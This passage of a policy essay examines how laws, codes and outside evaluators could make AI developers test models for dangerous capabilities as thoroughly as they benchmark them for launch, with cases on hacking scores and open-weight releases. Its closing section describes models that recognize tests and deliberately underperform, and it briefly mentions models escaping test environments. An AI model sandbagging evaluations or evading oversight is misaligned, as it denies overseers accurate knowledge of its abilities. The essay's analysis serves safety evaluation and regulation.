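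A company violates California's SB 53 if it ignores an elicitation promise in the framework it published under that law. But SB 53 doesn't require the framework to contain one. The company has to describe how it assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and it can decide how much detail to give about elicitation. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic prepared for SB 53 contain less that can be enforced about elicitation than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* or Anthropic's old policy. A promise worded as something the company only "seeks to" do would also be hard to enforce.

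The law may discourage specific promises. A company that promises ten attempts can be sued if it allows only one, while a company that promises only "appropriate" testing probably can't. A company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. A legal minimum for elicitation would remove the advantage of vague promises, because every company would have to meet it whatever its framework promised.

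SB 53 also bans a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. In the example, a company that reported one attempt and 10 million tokens would have accurately described a weak test. If it said the result was the most the model could do, the launch team's settings would be evidence that the statement was misleading. The attorney general would still have to show that the difference mattered to the risk.

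The attorney general sees less than the AI Office does. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, but doesn't require it to list the test settings. The developer can redact trade secrets if it explains the redactions and keeps the original for five years. The law protects certain safety employees who report violations, and they may be the most likely source of evidence. The law doesn't give the state access to the model or the power to block a release.

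New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's law closely and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to comply with their published frameworks, and the act bans materially false or misleading statements about risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These penalties are small for a company with billions in revenue but large compared with the cost of a better test. At AISI's average price, running 100 hacking tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000, one hundredth of California's maximum penalty. That figure excludes staff time and the cost of delaying a release, which could far exceed $1 million.

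Advertising or securities law might also apply if a company's marketing contradicted its risk reports about the same model, but this remains theoretical.

### What outside evaluators can confirm

Outside evaluators can't punish anyone, but they can tell regulators and the public whether a company's danger tests matched its launch tests. They can confirm only what the company's access lets them check. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access, each including everything in the level below. The last column of the table applies these levels to parity.

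| Level | Access to the model | Information about the company's set-up and tests | What an evaluator could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sending prompts and reading answers and reasoning; a helpful-only version | Assertions about elicitation | Only that the company says it matched the launch settings |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning and the probabilities of output tokens | Settings used when the model runs; detailed descriptions of test methods | Most numerical settings of the danger tests, but not whether the scaffold was as good |
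| AL3 | The model's internal workings | Scaffold architecture; full internal reports and transcripts | Full parity, if the company also shares its launch records |

At AL1, the company might just answer yes or no. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A similar statement about parity would put the company on record, and a false one could have legal consequences. But the evaluator could not check whether the statement was true.

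An evaluator with AL1 access could still run its own hacking test with ten attempts and 50 million tokens, even if the company shared no settings. If the model did much better than in the company's test, the company's result was probably too low. If it did no better, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the company had tested it well or both set-ups were poor.

At AL2, the evaluator would see the gap in the example, because a detailed description of the hacking test should include the single attempt and the token cap. It could compare these with any settings in the launch post. But it might not learn how the company's launch scaffold works until AL3. It could then rebuild that scaffold and try it on the hacking tasks.

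Even AL3 doesn't explicitly include records of launch tests. Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for dangerous-capability evaluations, so "full internal reports" most naturally means reports on those evaluations. A company that wanted an evaluator to confirm parity would also have to share the launch team's settings and results.

The evaluator can check parity without the rest of AL3, such as access to the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues note that a company can give different levels of access to the model and to information about it. The company could therefore share its full test records but let the evaluator use the model only through an ordinary interface. To protect a secret scaffold, it could show these records in a supervised room or through an account that expires.

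Charnock and colleagues believe AL1 matches what the Code calls best practice, AL2 the state of the art, and AL3 something more innovative. They treat AL1 as the minimum for outside evaluators under the Code, but warn that best practice won't always be enough to comply. On this reading, a company could sometimes meet its duties without giving the evaluator enough information to confirm parity. They think companies could provide AL2 now without significant security risks.

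#### Too little time

The Code's guideline of at least 20 business days also applies to outside evaluators, but they often get much less. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't build their own scaffolds, design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

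Comparing two settings files might take a day, so a short deadline is a poor excuse for skipping it. Running better tests takes longer. Astra's attack on a real browser took 41 hours, so a seven-day window fits only four such runs in sequence. An evaluator could run more in parallel if the company provided enough computing capacity, but it would still need time to read the results and fix any faults.

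To give the evaluators more time, the company may also have to delay the release or assign staff to support them. If the model changes during those 20 days, the evaluators would have to repeat at least some tests on the version the company releases.

#### Company control

The company usually chooses the evaluator and decides what information to share with it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in comments on the EU's access rules, cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model as an example of how this can limit a test. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging" and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. A low score from such a test is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

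The Code limits the company's control over the outside evaluator, which must be financially and operationally independent of the company. The company may not store or analyze the evaluator's test runs without permission, and the evaluator controls the publication of its findings, within the limits of confidentiality. The Model Report must also describe the access and resources the evaluator received, so the AI Office can see whether the evaluator had a week or a month for testing.

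The company can still go ahead without an outside evaluation if it searches early for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Unlike the AI Office, an outside evaluator can't demand the launch team's settings. If the company refuses to share them, the evaluator can say so in its report, and the AI Office can then request them.

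## Cases the rule misses

A parity rule takes its standard from what the developer has advertised. A developer that advertises little, or that doesn't yet know how much its model can do, can follow the rule and still test too weakly.

### Modes released after the safety tests

Developers often add a higher-compute mode to a model they have already tested. When OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to o3's system card because both used the same underlying model. It treated GPT-5's "pro" setting in much the same way, except that it also ran its biology tests in that setting because GPT-5 was close to the High threshold for biology.

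OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking on March 5, 2026, but the system card covers only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) found no public safety results for GPT-5.4 Pro, or for GPT-5.2 Pro from the previous December, though OpenAI may have tested both privately. They thought GPT-5.4 Pro was very unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, mainly because OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests would still apply.

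The draft parity rule would have covered GPT-5.4 Pro, since OpenAI published benchmark scores for it at launch. The rule works less well for a mode that arrives months later. A new headline score would trigger new tests, but customers would already have the mode while the safety team ran them. If the developer published no score for the mode, the rule would not trigger any tests.

A commenter under the essay suggests that OpenAI doesn't retest a pro mode because it is probably just software around the ordinary model. Attackers could build something similar, so a good safety test of the ordinary model should already allow for it. This argument is sound if the safety team used a comparable scaffold, but not if it gave the model a single attempt. OpenAI came close to using such a scaffold in 2025, when it scored biology questions by a vote among 32 answers.

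A higher-compute mode can score much higher than the ordinary model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* reports a score of 34.8% for Deep Think on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mahajan and a co-author found a similar effect when they accidentally ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the Thinking version on LAB-Bench, a biology research benchmark. The results were much better, and the mistake cost them $6,000.

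At that price, a developer could run ten such benchmarks on a new mode before release for about $60,000. Testing a new mode or product separately has precedents. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company ran its severe-risk evaluations on deep research, a web research agent built on an early version of o3, before launching it.

To save money, a developer could retest only where the ordinary model came close to a danger threshold, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. What counts as close depends on how much the new mode raises scores. If it adds 13 points on hard questions, as Deep Think did, any dangerous-capability test where the ordinary model scored 10 points below the threshold needs a rerun.

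A developer that decides not to retest can at least publish its reasons, which takes almost no effort. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, wrote of o3-pro that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would be similar or the time was better spent elsewhere, "they should just say that".

### Developers that publish no score

The draft rule does not cover slogans, and a developer can promote a model with little else. In the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI says the model's "advanced reasoning and multi-agent capabilities" give it state-of-the-art benchmark performance, but reports no scores. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several agents working together. xAI ran some of its refusal and sycophancy tests in both modes, but reports dangerous-capability results only for the single agent.

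The single agent solved 53% of the hacking tasks in Cybench, up from 43% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model did not exceed the current frontier of hacking ability and so did not substantially increase the risk. Several agents working together might have scored higher. xAI gives a technical reason for leaving the multi-agent mode out of its honesty test, but none for leaving it out of the hacking test.

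A drafter could close this gap by requiring dangerous-capability tests in every mode that the developer sells or promotes by name, whether or not the developer publishes a score for that mode. The safety team could reuse its existing tests, although running them with several agents would use more tokens than running them with one.

Models that a company keeps for its own use are a bigger problem, because the company has no need to advertise them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained a version of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model that was better at hacking than the one it released. It chose to publish a hacking score for the unreleased version, but a parity rule wouldn't have required it to test that version. An unreleased model can still cause harm if someone steals it or it breaks out of a test environment.

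Internal models need a minimum standard that doesn't depend on advertising. A developer could treat the best score its staff have recorded as a published score. Or it could keep raising the token budget until the score on the dangerous-capability tests levels off, and repeat the tests on a fixed schedule. At AISI's prices, running 100 hacking tasks ten times each every month would cost about $120,000 a year. Enforcement is harder, because outsiders may not know that the model exists.

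### Outsiders who get more from the model

Outside testers sometimes get much better results than the developer, as METR did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AI research tasks. The draft rule counts an outside score only if the developer repeats it in its advertising, so the rule wouldn't have required Anthropic to match METR's set-up.

Good scaffolds also spread from one company to another. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot got most of the model's launch scores by running it inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. An improvement to Claude Code could therefore make Kimi more capable without any work by Moonshot. A commenter under *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* points out that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist when the developer releases it, because users keep building scaffolds and fine-tuning it.

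The rule could count any outside score that beats the developer's own by more than a set tolerance, provided the method is public. The developer would then have to try that method on its dangerous-capability tests. This would take staff time to follow outside results and computing power to run the new tests. If the outsider kept the method secret, the developer would have to rely on a wider safety margin instead.

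Mahajan and a co-author propose a team of one to three people, based at an existing organization, to test leading models quickly after release. They expect computing to be the main cost and think funders would be interested in paying for it. Refusals could hide a closed model's dangerous abilities from such a team, so a high biology score would be a useful warning but a low one would mean little. With an open-weight model, the team could remove the refusals itself.

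### When hacking ability helps to sell the model

A high score on a dangerous-capability test usually brings a developer only extra work, but companies will pay for a model that can hack well enough to find flaws in their software before criminals do. In late 2025, OpenAI announced that its models' scores on hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI warned that coming models might reach its High threshold. It was also testing a product called Aardvark, an AI agent that finds software flaws and proposes patches.

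Anthropic likewise promoted the hacking ability of its Mythos models in 2026, and AISI found that the ability was substantial. A late version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. It completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The target was again small and undefended.

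AISI had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview before release, and the later version did better. AISI notes that a new version of the same model can change its estimate of what the best models can do. So even a developer keen to advertise hacking ability may have an out-of-date score.

This incentive can make parity almost meaningless for hacking. If a developer advertises its score on the same benchmark that it uses to assess danger, the two set-ups match automatically, even if both token budgets are far too small. The incentive to test hacking thoroughly also doesn't extend to biological weapons, where a high score is unlikely to attract customers. And a company that sells hacking ability may still want to stay below the level at which its own policy restricts a release.

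Testers with their own tasks can check whether the developer's score is too low or too high. AISI does this, but it needs skilled staff, access to the model and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. An easier remedy is to compare the developer's dangerous-capability tests with each other. OpenAI, for instance, should have to explain why GPT-6 Astra got 41 hours to attack a browser but only five hours for a self-improvement test.

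### Claims of low ability: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot advertised that it had made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. In October 2026 it announced that it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. In early November it published the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anyone with enough hardware can now run the model and train it further.

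Moonshot noticed that K3.1 Pro's hacking ability rose steadily during training. The company traced this to security material mixed into the general training data and to security tasks the model trained on. For the public release, it removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

It then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had up to three attempts per task to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing that material therefore canceled only about a sixth of the gain over K3.

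Even that effect could be due to chance. The same test gave 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and 57.1% for another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*. All five scores are what a test with 21 tasks would produce, for 7, 12, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved. If there were 21 tasks, the two versions of K3.1 Pro differed by just two. The standard error of the difference would be

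√[(0.905 × 0.095 + 0.810 × 0.190) ÷ 21] ≈ 0.107

or 10.7 points, which is more than the 9.5-point difference itself. The true number of tasks could be a multiple of 21, but even with 63 tasks the difference would be only about one and a half standard errors. The improvement over K3 is too large to explain in this way.

#### Whether retraining could restore the ability

Neither Maier nor The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* mentions Moonshot trying to retrain the released model on hacking and test it again. Without such a test, the 81.0% measures what the model can do as released, but not what it could do after someone retrained it on the missing material. Much of the security material in general training data is probably public, so an attacker could collect it again, though the practice tasks would take more work to rebuild.

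K3.1 Pro's size gives some protection because its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes at ordinary precision, far too much for a home computer. But a well-funded criminal group or a government could rent enough hardware to run it.

A parity rule wouldn't require a retraining test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line coding tasks, among its headline claims. The company ran the model at maximum reasoning effort, mostly in Claude Code. It didn't retrain the finished model to get its headline scores, so it could comply with the rule by using the same settings in its hacking test, without any retraining.

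A high score sets a standard of effort for the danger tests, but a claim that a model is bad at something doesn't. The draft rule's final term might still apply, since it requires the developer to use any easy way it knows to raise the danger score. Moonshot knows which material it took out, but it could argue that retraining such a large model isn't easy.

The rule therefore needs a separate trigger for claims of low or reduced ability. Before publishing the weights, a developer that makes such a claim should fine-tune the version it plans to release on the kind of material it removed, then repeat the test. This would take computing power and time, and the developer would have to secure the more dangerous model it created. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within 12 days of launch. If it had started this test at launch and taken the 20 business days that the EU Code gives as an example,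 the weights would have come out around November 20.

An easier fix is to base the release decision on the 90.5% score, which Moonshot already has. That score gives a rough idea of what the model could do if someone restored the material, though a skilled attacker who trained the model specifically for hacking might do better.

#### Moonshot's reasons for releasing the weights

Moonshot's case for releasing K3.1 Pro doesn't depend on the model being harmless. It aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Its published scores on two other hacking benchmarks fit this claim. On ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%, compared with 83.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 100% for Astra. On ExploitGym, K3.1 Pro scored 20.7%, compared with 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 42.4% for Astra.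 Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

A closed model is easier to control than an open model with the same ability, since its developer can block users and improve its filters. Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, the developer can do neither. In The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI describes the growing hacking ability of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

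Government institutes could run the retraining test if developers gave them time before publishing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a partial precedent. The two institutes tested K3's hacking ability after it launched in July, 11 days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. Fine-tuning a model of that size would probably take longer.

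### Models that hold back during tests

Equal settings give equal effort only if the model tries equally hard in both tests. Suppose a model could solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but it recognizes the test and deliberately fails half of the tasks it could solve. It scores 30%, even with the same tools and token budget as in the launch tests. The model has less reason to hold back on an ordinary coding benchmark, so the safety team's set-up could reproduce the advertised score there and still miss half of the hacking ability.

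Extra attempts may not help. The formula for repeated attempts treats each failure as independent, but a model that recognizes the task on every attempt can fail every time.

Developers can look for signs of test awareness in what a model writes. In xAI's audits, Grok 4.20 wrote about 9% of the time that it might be in a test. xAI cautions that this low rate doesn't rule out awareness the model never expresses. The company has tried to make its test scenarios more realistic, which takes skilled work and has to continue as models get better at spotting tests.

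Fine-tuning can also reveal a hidden ability, but it needs computing power and examples of good answers. It may also teach the model new skills, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model was holding back. Mahajan and a co-author suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to estimate how much a model is underperforming. An outside team could do this only with open weights or unusually deep access to a closed model.
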